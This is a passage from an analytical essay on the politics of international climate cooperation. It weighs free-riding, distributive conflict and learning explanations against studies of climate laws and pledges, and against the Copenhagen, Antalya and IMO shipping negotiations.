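The American exit also changed the bargaining among the remaining countries. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by developed countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 percent and Russia for 17 percent, so once the United States had left, Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia obtained more credit for the carbon its forests absorb, and the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect the following year. The other countries therefore reacted to the American exit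 by making more concessions for a weaker treaty, a response that would not appear in a count of national policies.

### Owners with everything to lose

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that conflicts at home are hard to settle because of the assets people own. Some assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, contribute to climate change and lose value when governments cut emissions, while others, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value when governments do not. Workers' skills count as assets too, so a coal miner and a mining company have some of the same interests.

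In the theory, policy and political power also affect each other. Owners of valuable assets can afford more lobbying, and governments hesitate to harm a large industry even if it does not lobby. A policy that makes coal mines less valuable therefore also weakens the coal industry politically, which makes the next policy easier to pass. Blocking a policy has the opposite effect. Either side can win for good, or policy can swing back and forth if neither gains enough of an advantage.

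Colgan and colleagues call climate politics "existential" when something central to its owner could disappear. Their example is Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people whose logo is an "on" button. Its coal mine and power plants employ 8,000 residents, and most of the others depend on those jobs. An investor can sell shares in a coal company and buy something else, but a miner may have to retrain for a job that pays less. The theory therefore predicts that owners who cannot easily switch will resist most stubbornly.

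It also separates free-riding from obstruction. A free-rider wants other countries to cut their emissions as much as possible. A country that depends on oil exports wants no country to cut, because any cut reduces demand for its oil. Colgan and colleagues cite Saudi Arabia's attempts to undermine the UN climate panel's report on limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. A free-rider would have had no reason to discourage other countries from acting. In the deadlock game, country A still gained 1 from every cut B made. A large oil exporter may lose from B's cuts as well as its own, and would then want compensation for both.

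The theory is discouraging for Tuvalu, even if nobody in Australia wishes it harm. In the theory, political power depends on the market value of what people own, and an atoll's land and fisheries are worth little compared with Australian coal. The most valuable threatened assets belong to the rich. In 2017, institutional investors holding $22 trillion asked the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement, in order to protect their investments. A government that responds to such pressure might protect Miami and neglect the Marshall Islands. Lobbying would have led it to give little weight to the people who own least, without anyone deciding that their lives matter less.

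Colgan and colleagues mainly illustrate the theory with examples rather than testing it statistically. Many owners hold assets of both kinds, and oil-rich Norway is relatively favourable to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues attribute Norway's position partly to its culture and partly to its having turned oil revenue into a national investment fund, whose holdings are easier to convert into non-oil assets than an oil field is.

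### What free-riding actually predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, made a more basic objection to Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. They argued that standard models of free-riding don't predict that countries will match each other's efforts or that they will do nothing without a treaty. If so, evidence that countries do neither is not evidence against free-riding.

A variant of the ten-country example shows why. Suppose each unit of cuts still gives every country a benefit of 1, but each further cut costs more than the last, so that cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. After *a* units, a small further cut costs *a* per unit. A selfish country cuts until this cost reaches its own benefit of 1, so it cuts 1 unit. The ten together do best if each cuts 10 units, because each unit brings them a total benefit of 10. Without a treaty, every country therefore makes some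 cuts, but only a tenth of what would be best. Each gains 9.5, compared with 50 if they all cooperated fully.

In this example, a country cuts emissions by 1 unit whatever the others do. If the largest emitter stopped cutting, the other nine would continue as before, or cut slightly more if cuts are substitutes. These models therefore predict a steady or rising number of climate policies after 2001.

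The title of Aklin and Mildenberger's 2023 rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, puts the burden of proof on those who claim that states free-ride, with some justification. If free-riding is compatible with a state acting alone, and with it either ignoring or offsetting other countries' efforts, then those who make the claim need some other evidence that free-riding is happening.

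The Kyoto record shows that, contrary to popular belief, some countries will act before a treaty forces everyone to. The record is still consistent with the claim that countries do too little because most of the benefit goes abroad. Testing that claim requires comparing what a government will pay to avoid a tonne of emissions with the harm that tonne does to its own people. The American carbon figures make this comparison possible for the United States, but many countries still have no such figures.

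Distributive conflict explains the timing of climate policy better than free-riding does. Australia's share of the benefits from global cuts changed little between 2002 and 2007, yet its new government ratified Kyoto on the day it took office. Both theories can be true, however. Free-riding may explain why even a government that perfectly represented its people would cut emissions too little, and distributive conflict may explain why actual governments cut more or less than that.

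### Climate laws that rise together

Newer studies look at many countries at once. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) used a database of climate laws from 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024. For each country and year, he compared the number of laws it passed with the number that all the others had passed the year before. He allowed for lasting differences between countries and for a steady trend in each country.

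When the number of laws elsewhere doubled, a country's chance of passing at least one the next year was about 19 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 34 percent. Melnick ran the same test with two indices of how strict climate and environmental policies are, covering 40 to 50 mostly larger countries. When the average score of the other countries rose by one point, a country's own score was about 0.85 points higher the next year. All these relationships were positive, but they should have been negative if one country's cuts mainly substituted for another's.

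However, the total for "all other countries" in a given year is nearly the same for France as for Kenya. So the test mostly shows that countries pass climate laws in the same years, which would also happen if cheaper solar panels or a new scientific report influenced each of them separately. An earlier version without the trends gave figures of 0.99 and 1.01 for the two indices. The result would be near 1 if every country had become stricter at a similar pace without responding to the others. Adding the trends removes steady growth, but not the year-to-year swings that countries share.

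Another weakness of the law database is that it also includes laws on adaptation, and a country that builds sea walls is neither free-riding nor cooperating. Melnick describes the results as simple correlations used to probe an assumption of the models, and warns against reading them as causal.

Melnick then used American elections to get better evidence of causation. Trump's victory in November 2016 made other countries expect less climate action from the United States, and Joe Biden's in November 2020 made them expect more. If they treated their own efforts as substitutes for American ones, they should have passed more climate laws after Trump won and fewer after Biden won. He estimated how much the monthly rate of new climate laws jumped at each election.

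| Election | Average chance that a country passed a climate law in a month | Change at the election | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2016 | 10.9% | −2.0 points | 1.9 |
| Biden, 2020 | 11.6% | +7.0 points | 2.0 |

The fall in 2016 is small enough to be chance. But an increase of more than about 2 points would be hard to reconcile with the estimate, so other countries did not sharply increase their own efforts to compensate for Trump.

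The jump in 2020 is large, but Biden's election may not have caused it. Governments were due to update their Paris pledges around then, and many were writing recovery plans for the pandemic. Melnick found similar results after adjusting for the month and for trends in each country, but such adjustments cannot easily separate the effect of the election from a coinciding burst of activity. Laws also take months or years to draft. And if news about American policy was driving other countries' laws, Trump's victory should have had the bigger effect, because it surprised most people, whereas polls had pointed to Biden's for months.

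### Learning from other countries

Melnick explains the positive relationships with a model in which countries learn from one another whether a green economy pays. Two countries act in turn. Neither knows the economic return on climate policy, but each has some private information about it. The second country sees how much the first has done and infers how optimistic the first was about the return.

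Suppose the second country's payoff is *r*√*A* − *a*/2, where *A* is the total effort of both countries, *a* is its own effort and *r* is its estimate of the return. It then wants total effort to equal *r*². If it thinks *r* is 3, it wants a total of 9, so it contributes 5 when the first country contributes 4. If the first country contributes 5 instead and the second learns nothing from this, the second free-rides by contributing only 4. But if the extra effort convinces it that *r* is 3.5, it wants a total of 12.25 and contributes 7.25. In this example, raising *r* from 3 to just under 3.2 is enough to offset free-riding. Melnick shows more generally that learning outweighs free-riding when the second country is optimistic enough relative to its aversion to investing in policies that may fail.

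The second country in this model is entirely selfish, and it doesn't need to trust the first because it is responding to information about its own gains. A positive relationship between countries' policies is therefore not enough to show that they face an assurance problem, let alone that they care about each other.

If the model is right, countries where people take climate change more seriously should have stricter policies. Melnick found this in survey data from 31 countries in Europe and Latin America. A one-point increase in average concern, on a four-point scale, was associated with policies that were 0.80 points stricter on a ten-point scale. But when he controlled for changes shared by all the countries in each year, this fell to 0.20. Three quarters of the apparent relationship came from concern and strictness rising everywhere at the same time, and the test on laws may have the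 same problem.

Melnick also used a survey of about 900 climate negotiators and scientists, who rated the ambition of various countries' pledges. Countries with higher-rated pledges later had slightly stricter policies, by about 0.02 points for each point of rating. He takes this as a sign that one country's beliefs can inspire action in another. A simpler explanation is that experts can tell which governments are serious.

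The individual cases are more convincing. South Korea learned fairly directly from the European Union. Its governing party campaigned in 2020 on a Green New Deal explicitly modeled on the EU's plan, and officials from the two sides later met to compare policies. Canada's stronger target of 2021 looks more like coordination between close trading partners, since it came two months after Biden and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had agreed to align their climate policies. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, South Africa unexpectedly promised to cut emissions 34 percent below the expected level by 2020. Its president never explained why, but China, India and Brazil had recently made ambitious pledges.

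### Who follows whom

Rowan (2025), whose work Melnick cites as evidence of conditional cooperation, ran a sharper test using the pledges that governments updated for the 2021 Glasgow conference. Rowan compared three theories by checking whether countries followed the partners they deal with most. If free-riding to gain a competitive advantage is the main problem, a country should weaken its target when its trading partners have set strong ones. If countries cooperate conditionally, a country should strengthen its target when governments it knows well have set strong ones. If distributive conflict is the main problem, other countries' targets should make no difference.

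Of the 112 countries whose targets Rowan could compare, 73 had strengthened them since 2015, nine had left them unchanged and 30 had weakened them. Countries that strengthened their targets typically did so by 14 percentage points. Those that weakened them, mostly developing countries, typically did so by 40 points.

For each country, Rowan then averaged other countries' 2015 targets in two ways, giving more weight either to its larger trading partners or to governments that belonged to many of the same international organisations. Countries whose trading partners had set targets one point stronger in 2015 promised about one point more in 2021, with a range of uncertainty from 0.4 to 1.6. The competition theory predicts the opposite. When Rowan included both averages in the same analysis, the effect of trading partners faded, while that of fellow members remained in nearly every version.

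Because the averages differ between countries, this test does not simply pick up years in which everyone was ambitious. Its weakness is that governments that share many organisations tend to be alike in other ways. Denmark and Sweden, for example, have similar voters, industries and incomes, and might have strengthened their targets even if neither had noticed the other. When Rowan compared countries only within the same region, the estimate for fellow members was about as large but no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

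None of these tests found that countries weakened their targets because others had strong ones, which is fairly strong evidence against the prediction that they would. The results are weaker evidence that countries trust one another, because a target is only a promise, and a government can match its friends' promises without intending to keep its own.

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a paper published by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the emissions cuts pledged by the United States with those pledged by all other countries, both measured against forecasts made before the pledges. In their original Paris pledges for 2030, other countries promised to cut 3.9 tonnes for each tonne the United States promised to cut. In the updated pledges, the figure was 2.5 to 3.0 tonnes. For 2050, it is 7.0 to 10.8 tonnes.

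The 2030 ratios are below the roughly six tonnes that a purely selfish United States would need to justify the Obama administration's carbon value, although they would be enough at a concern weight of 0.2. They do not show that American pledges caused the others, because the ratios would still be positive if every country had set its target in isolation. Matching the American cut in percentage terms would take a ratio of about seven, so by that measure the other countries promised less than the United States for 2030.

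### After the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has since dropped its pledge. It left the Paris Agreement again, and Trump ordered its withdrawal from the UN climate convention. The United States was absent for the second year running from the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, where 197 nations were represented, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026).

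No other government has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, though some should have by now if governments cooperated only when the largest economy did. China's environment minister told a meeting of governments in June that the process "will not stop, or even slow down" because some countries are absent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). A minister would probably say so in any case, but governments' new emissions targets are better evidence. In September 2025, eight months after Trump's return to office, China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. In November 2025, after its members had argued for months about the cost to industry, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by between 66.25 and 72.5 percent from 1990 levels by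 2035.

Other countries have probably not raised their pledges enough to offset the American withdrawal. The UN's annual report on the gap between pledges and goals found in October 2026 that the world would warm by 2.6 degrees this century if the remaining countries kept their pledges. That was 0.3 degrees more than the previous year's comparable estimate, according to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026).

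The report found that emissions across the G20 slowed in 2025, with the United States as the main exception. Some of the American emissions came from data centres and a cold winter, so they do not reflect only Trump's policies.

On the whole, these reactions fit the distributive conflict explanation best, since governments seem to be following domestic politics. They also fit the standard free-riding model, in which each country does what suits it regardless of the others. They fit the strict assurance explanation worst. A weaker version may still hold, in which countries would promise more if the United States came back, but its departure does not lead them to cut emissions less. The surveys found the same asymmetry among voters.

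It is too early to be confident about any of this. Governments were preparing most of the new pledges before Trump's return, and power plants take years to build or cancel. Other governments may also regard the American absence as temporary. Gelles and Friedman reported that some at Antalya were already looking ahead to the possible election of a Democrat in 2028. A country that expects the United States back in a few years has little reason to leave, even if its cooperation is conditional. A withdrawal that everyone thought permanent would test other countries' commitment more.

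### Acting alone without caring

None of these studies measured concern for other countries, and outside observers cannot infer it from a government's unilateral cuts. In the ten-country example with rising costs, a selfish country cuts 1 unit. If it also gives weight *w* to the other nine countries' benefits, it cuts 1 + 9*w* units, or 2.8 units at a weight of 0.2. But a selfish country would also cut 2.8 units if each unit brought it benefits of 2.8, including cleaner air, cheaper power and sales of clean technology.

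China may be expanding clean energy out of self-interest. It builds more solar and wind power than any other country and sells solar panels, batteries and electric cars to the rest of the world, but it has also continued to build coal plants. A government that wants cheap, secure energy and a large export industry would be expected to do this whether or not it thinks about Tuvalu. China's clean energy still helps Tuvalu, and a treaty can make use of it.

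A government's reaction to the American withdrawals could in principle show more about how much it cares about other countries. If each degree of warming does more damage than the last, a government that cares about others has more reason to make up for another country's retreat, because it counts the extra harm to everyone. The apparent lack of such an effort since 2025 is consistent with governments caring little about others. But it is also consistent with governments that care and have already done as much as their voters or industries will accept.

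Countries and cities appear more likely to adopt policies to cut emissions as they learn that climate change will harm them, but not if they are unsure whether it will or expect to benefit. A government that valued foreigners' losses as much as its own citizens' would have a strong reason to act even if its own territory were safe. This pattern suggests that harm at home affects policy more than harm abroad, but it does not show how much more. Pressure from voters and lobbyists with property at risk could explain it as easily as the government's own values.

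As with climate finance, the best evidence of a country's motives comes from actions that bring it almost no domestic benefit, such as leaving exportable coal in the ground. Databases of climate laws rarely separate such actions from those with clear domestic benefits, such as subsidies for a local battery factory. Until researchers separate them, a rising number of laws is good evidence that countries are willing to act, but it does little to show why.

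## Who blocked agreement in the climate talks, and why

At climate conferences, delegates object to particular words and give their reasons, sometimes to people whose countries may not survive. Databases of laws do not provide this kind of evidence. Delegates choose their reasons with an audience in mind, but readers can check those reasons against what the same government did in later talks.

### Copenhagen and the survival argument

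Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first targets, which ran until 2012. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of about 40 countries, wanted to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. More than 100 countries backed that limit, while the largest emitters preferred 2 degrees. The island states argued that at 2 degrees the sea would eventually make the lowest islands uninhabitable. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, told the conference that "the fate of my country rests in your hands".

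On the last day in Copenhagen, about 30 countries worked on the text of an agreement, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled its main points among themselves. In the resulting Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised a scientific view that warming should stay below 2 degrees, and promised to consider a limit of 1.5 degrees in a review by 2015. Each country would list its own target or actions for 2020. Rich countries offered $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. A leaked note from the UN climate secretariat had estimated that the offers countries had made by then to limit emissions would lead to about 3 degrees of warming.

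Sudan's delegate, Lumumba Di-Aping, said the Accord asked Africa to sign "a suicide pact, an incineration pact" so that a few countries could stay dominant. He compared its values to those behind the Holocaust. Fry likened the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver for betraying his people.

The rich countries' delegates attacked the comparison and defended the deal as the best available, but none of them argued that Tuvalu would be safe at 2 degrees. Sweden's chief negotiator called the reference to the Holocaust despicable. Britain's climate secretary, Ed Miliband, said the document was imperfect but that rejecting it would hold up money for poor countries. Earlier in the conference, the American envoy, Todd Stern, had acknowledged his country's part in past emissions but "categorically" rejected guilt or reparations.

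China's position was harder to interpret. Mark Lynas, a British writer who was in the room as an adviser to the Maldives, reported that the Chinese delegate wanted to remove the 1.5 degree figure. The president of the Maldives, Mohamed Nasheed, replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The figure stayed only in the clause about the review. Lynas also reported that China struck out a promise by rich countries to cut their own emissions by 80 percent by 2050, which would have required nothing of China directly.

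One explanation is that an 80 percent cut by rich countries would have indirectly capped developing countries' emissions, because the leaders were also discussing a 50 percent cut in the world's emissions by 2050. Suppose rich and developing countries each emit 50 units. Halving the total leaves 50, of which the rich countries would use 10. Developing countries would then have to live within 40, a cut of 20 percent, while their populations and incomes grew. If China was avoiding this cap, it was bargaining over how to divide the remaining emissions.

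Mistrust played a part too. The United States made its support for the $100 billion depend on outside checks of China's emissions. China agreed only to "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. China's reluctance to accept inspection is some evidence of deadlock, but it resists outside scrutiny in many other areas as well.

The charge that large emitters accepted mass death is partly right about what they knew, because they had estimates that their offers would miss even their own 2 degree goal. Disbelief in the danger therefore does not explain the result. But each government controlled only its own offer, and a free-riding government could also have known that the total was too small. The large emitters did not noticeably raise their offers after hearing the islands' argument. This could be because they gave little weight to others' survival, or because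 they had already promised as much as their legislatures might pass.

Tuvalu was among the six countries that kept the conference from adopting the Accord. The Maldives, also a country of low atolls, pleaded with the others to accept it. The two had much the same stake in the climate but apparently disagreed about whether a weak agreement was better than none. A vote against a climate text is therefore weak evidence of how much a country values survival.

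The islands got more of what they wanted in 2015, when governments agreed in Paris to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5 degrees, though no country was obliged to meet that goal. At the American delegation's insistence, the conference also decided that the agreement's article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation, so the islands gave up a claim that might have cost rich countries money.

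### Naming the fuels

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement address emissions but don't specify which fuels countries should give up. From 2021, a growing number of governments tried to change that.

| Conference | Proposed wording | Main resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | Phase out coal power without carbon capture | India, China | "Phase down" instead |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Phase down all fossil fuels | Saudi Arabia and other exporters | No such wording |
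| Dubai, 2023 | Phase out fossil fuels | Saudi Arabia and other exporters | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels" |
| Baku, 2024 | Repeat the Dubai wording | Saudi Arabia, the Arab Group | Not repeated |
| Belém, 2025 | A roadmap for the transition | Saudi Arabia, the Arab Group, Russia, India | No roadmap in the decision |

In Glasgow, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, asked how developing countries could promise to phase out coal and fossil fuel subsidies when they still had to deal with poverty. He cited subsidised cooking gas, which had let poor households stop burning wood indoors. In the final session, India proposed "phase down" instead of "phase out". The Marshall Islands' envoy, Tina Stege, accepted the change "with the greatest reluctance" because other parts of the package mattered to her country.

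India's argument has some force. India emits about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person each year, compared with about 14 in the United States, and gets most of its electricity from coal. Wording that targets coal alone therefore burdens India much more than richer countries that burn oil and gas. India proposed phasing down all fossil fuels the next year in Sharm el-Sheikh, which fits this complaint. That would have been an odd proposal if India had been using development only as an excuse to avoid any limit, but it was also fairly safe, because India could expect oil exporters to block it.

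India has since moved closer to the exporters. In Antalya in 2026, it was among the countries that resisted restoring the wording on fossil fuels (Outlook India, *COP31 Stalls*, 2026). It also rejected a voluntary pledge on electrification, citing economic concerns and asking for more climate finance (Das, *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans*, 2026). Yadav argued there that the global South cannot bear the burden of historical emissions (Hindustan Times, *Global South cannot bear burden of historical emissions, says Bhupender Yadav*, 2026). India's opening statement relied on the same principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries do more (Governance Now, *India reaffirms commitment to climate multilateralism*, 2026). These are mainly claims about who should pay, so the most natural reading is that this is a bargaining problem,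 although nobody has offered India enough money to test that.

Saudi Arabia gives a different reason, which is that governments should limit emissions and leave the choice of fuel alone. During the Dubai conference, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, urged its members in a letter to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. In Baku, a Saudi official said the Arab Group would "not accept any text that targets any specific sectors, including fossil fuel". The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, put it more gently in Antalya: "What unites us is the goal, and not necessarily the path to reach it" (AFP, in Muser Press, *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure*, 2026). The Saudi delegation wanted the text to promote carbon capture, which would let countries go on burning oil and gas with lower emissions.

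### Poor countries and rich exporters

India and Saudi Arabia often object together. Both belong to the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that also includes China, and both cite a right to develop. But average income in Saudi Arabia is about a dozen times India's, which affects what a refusal implies about each country's motives.

Suppose that giving up some coal or oil would cost a country $3 and spare people elsewhere $10 of damage. If everyone has the same income, a country that refuses has a concern weight below 0.3. If the country is so poor that a dollar is worth four times as much to its people as to the people it would spare, its loss counts as 12 against their 10, and it could refuse even if it valued everyone equally. If the country is so rich that a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to its people, its loss counts as 0.75, and refusing would imply a weight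 below 0.075. The same refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of indifference when it comes from a rich exporter.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to India. Many of the people climate change will hurt most are as poor as the poorest Indians, and many live in India. Coal smoke also kills Indians now. A government protecting its people's welfare would weigh these harms against cheap power, but India's state-owned coal company and mining regions also influence the decision.

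The Saudi government earned $119 billion from oil in the first nine months of 2026, according to AFP. That was 52 percent of its income and roughly $3,400 per resident. A regional war that began in February has damaged tourism and aviation, the industries that were supposed to replace oil, and the International Monetary Fund expects the economy to shrink by 3.3 percent this year. Anna Jacobs, a security analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute, told AFP she was not surprised the country had become more aggressive about the wording. Saudi Arabia had resisted similar wording in better years, however, so the war can explain only the added aggression.

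Even in Saudi Arabia, revenue and welfare overlap, because oil money pays for schools and hospitals as well as for the monarchy's hold on power. Iraq and Nigeria are harder cases, because they depend on oil and also have many poor citizens. Still, the Saudi position is close to deadlock, since the country would lose from an agreement that worked. Compensation, the usual remedy, would be expensive. At this year's rate, the government's oil revenue is about $159 billion a year, well above the $116 billion that developed countries raised in 2022 for the climate needs of the entire developing world. Covering the losses from a gradual transition would cost much less at first, but voters in donor countries might still object to compensating Saudi Arabia before Bangladesh.

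### Two accounts of Antalya

The November 2026 conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its cover decision, a broad political statement that the hosts negotiate alongside the technical decisions. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, called theirs the Antalya Pact. Pardikar (2026) notes in *COP31 Did Not “Collapse,” It Revealed the Weakness of “Cover Decisions”* that cover decisions carry less legal weight than the technical decisions and that nobody monitors them.

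Under the final draft, governments would have reaffirmed the 1.5 degree goal while acknowledging that warming will pass it. They would also have aimed to get 35 percent of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035 and to expand carbon capture to gigatonne levels, according to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026). The first draft explicitly called for a transition away from fossil fuels, but later drafts did not, and the last one recalled the Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels, according to *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (Inter Press Service, 2026). Negotiators had also replaced a figure of at least $120 billion a year for adaptation with an ambition to triple adaptation funding from an unspecified starting point.

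The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to *COP31* (2026), published on 23 November by the specialist website Carbon Brief. The next day Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, blamed the EU. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung wrote that the EU had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition, and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

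The two accounts agree on who said no in the final session but differ on whose refusal caused the failure. Saudi Arabia and its allies refused a text that mentioned fossil fuels, and the EU and its allies then refused one that didn't, so the answer depends on which refusal one starts from. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, called it "unconscionable" to leave out fossil fuels and told AFP that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference.

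Much of Third World Network's inside story relies on unnamed sources. These sources claimed that an EU minister used a "threatening tone" with a developing country, that negotiators from several vulnerable states asked the presidency to leave out the roadmap, and that Panama was almost alone in supporting it at a meeting of developing countries. An unnamed country also accused the EU of hypocrisy for buying African gas while calling for an end to fossil fuels. These claims may be true, but the people making them had an interest in blaming the EU.

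Other evidence supports the more general claim that vulnerable states were divided. Pardikar reports that the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Panama openly objected in the closing session. Ghana, speaking for the African countries, said it would accept the pact despite its deficiencies, and Nepal said it would not be good to go home without one. As in Copenhagen, countries that expect severe damage disagreed about whether to accept a weak text.

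The numbers on each side are less reliable. Inter Press Service counted more than 130 countries that wanted to reaffirm the Dubai agreement, while Chatterjee and Kung counted more than 100 developing countries that did not support the EU's demand. Fewer than 200 countries took part, so at least 30 or so appear on both lists. Some may have been willing to repeat the Dubai wording but not endorse Brazil's roadmap, which Brazil issued as a voluntary initiative after failing to get it into the Belém decision. Third World Network also counted whole negotiating groups, and some members may disagree with their group's position.

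The EU wanted the text to address fossil fuels and African countries wanted money for adaptation, so they could have traded. But Pardikar reports that the EU obstructed the talks on finance, and that Japan, the UK and Canada largely took the same side. The EU was therefore asking poorer countries for a concession without offering to pay for it. That weakens its claim to have been defending the vulnerable, though it may have sincerely thought that a text promoting carbon capture and omitting fossil fuels was worse than no text.

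Even a generous trade might have failed, because adaptation money for Africa does nothing for Saudi Arabia, which could still have objected. The offer could have isolated the oil exporters, but under a consensus rule an isolated country can still block agreement unless the chair is willing to overrule it.

The failure also did less damage than it appeared from the headlines. The Dubai wording still stands, governments adopted several technical decisions, and the pact would not have obliged anyone to burn less oil. Before the talks ended, Tonga's prime minister, Fatafehi Fakafānua, said, "We don't need more negotiations. We just need more action" (Delgado and Fraser, 2026, *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*).

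### What a veto hides

A failed conference can be misleading because the text may have had nearly unanimous support. If each of 197 countries has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is only about 14 percent. If each has a 98 percent chance, it falls to 2 percent. Real countries negotiate in groups, so the chance is higher than this, but a text that nearly everyone supports can still fail most of the time.

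Negotiators weaken the text in advance to satisfy the countries most likely to object. A weak decision that passes is therefore a poor guide to what the typical country wants, and so is a strong one that fails. In Belém, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not mention them.

An objection counts only if the chair lets it, as Bolivia found in 2010. In Dubai, the chair adopted the main decision before the small island states had entered the room, and their spokeswoman, Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, could only protest afterwards. In Baku, the chair adopted the finance goal and then let India object. No chair has bypassed Saudi Arabia in this way on a major decision about fossil fuels. Al Gore, the former American vice president, told AFP it was "literally insane" that the world's top oil exporter had a de facto veto.

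The rule also protects countries that keep quiet, because once Saudi Arabia has objected, other producers do not need to. A government can support strong wording because it expects someone else to block it. Some of the 130 countries that supported naming fossil fuels in Antalya may have done this. One possible example is Australia, which chaired the negotiations while planning new coal mines. A few objectors can therefore block an agreement that most countries want, but their objections can also hide reluctance among many others.

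Agreements outside the formal talks help to distinguish coordination failure from indifference, since nobody can veto them. Counts of the countries that signed the voluntary electrification goal in Antalya range from 80 to more than 90. Far fewer have joined the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, which Denmark and Costa Rica started in 2021 for governments that will stop licensing new oil and gas production, and no very large producer is a member. Few governments with much oil seem willing to promise to leave it in the ground, even though many will promise to use more electricity.

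The consensus rule is difficult to change because changing it requires consensus. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed letting countries vote when all efforts at consensus had failed, but the other parties never agreed. In Antalya, the parties again failed to reach consensus on how they make decisions, so the item moves automatically to the next conference's agenda, Chatterjee and Kung report. Some weapons talks have the same difficulty.

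### Shipping, where countries can vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can adopt rules by vote, so its record can help show how much of the difficulty in the climate talks comes from requiring consensus. Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 IMO members set a goal of reaching net zero by around 2050.

In April 2025 countries approved a plan to cut shipping emissions, the Net-Zero Framework, with 63 in favour, 16 against and 24 abstaining. Each ship would have to lower its emissions per unit of energy, with two levels of target. A ship that missed a target would buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which level it had missed. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping. Small island states had wanted a flat charge on all emissions and considered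 the framework a compromise, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

The framework is a better test than any COP decision of whether states will accept penalties that bind everyone. It would apply to large ships whatever flag they flew, so no country could easily avoid paying while its competitors paid. Most countries that took a position in April accepted it, as we would expect of free-riders who gain from a binding rule. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters voted against it, as we would expect under deadlock or distributive conflict. The test is imperfect because a country far from its markets may lose from higher freight costs, however much it cares about the climate.

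Final adoption needed two thirds of the votes at a meeting in October 2025. A week before, three members of Trump's cabinet threatened countries that supported the framework with extra port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and said the United States would not stand for it. Some diplomats told reporters anonymously that American officials had also threatened delegates in person. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and countries voted 57 to 49 in favor, with 21 abstaining.

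At least 41 of those 57 had not voted against the framework in April. China, for example, had voted for it. The threats are a more likely cause of the shift than a loss of concern for other countries or a change of mind about the science, because six months is a short time for so many governments to change in either way. Some governments also had doubts about costs and missing technical rules, and others may have concluded from Washington's hostility that the framework would not work.

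This was the reverse of Nordhaus's climate club, with penalties for joining instead of for staying out. In Barrett's ten-country example, each member of a four-country treaty gains only 0.5, so penalizing members by slightly more than that is enough to break up the treaty. The countries that gave way may have had more to lose from American retaliation than they stood to gain from cleaner ships, and may have been neither mistrustful of each other nor indifferent to the islands.

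The United States went beyond free-riding, since a free-rider would have let other countries clean up their ships. But the shipping charge would also have raised the cost of carrying American goods, so the United States could not have avoided that cost by letting others go ahead. The administration said it was concerned about the cost to Americans, and it faced the same domestic pressures that were behind its other climate decisions.

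The year's delay did not produce agreement. In September 2026 the framework "emerged largely intact" from another round of talks, despite a push by the United States and oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). By late November, several delegations were arguing that the treaty on ship pollution did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO then reassigned the day it had reserved for a vote to ordinary committee business (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*).

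Most countries, now including China again, still supported the framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed "a handful of countries" for the second postponement, on 4 December. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification. So the IMO was acting as if it needed consensus, although it can decide by vote. Winning a vote would not have ended the American threats, and the countries that lost might have refused to carry out the rules.

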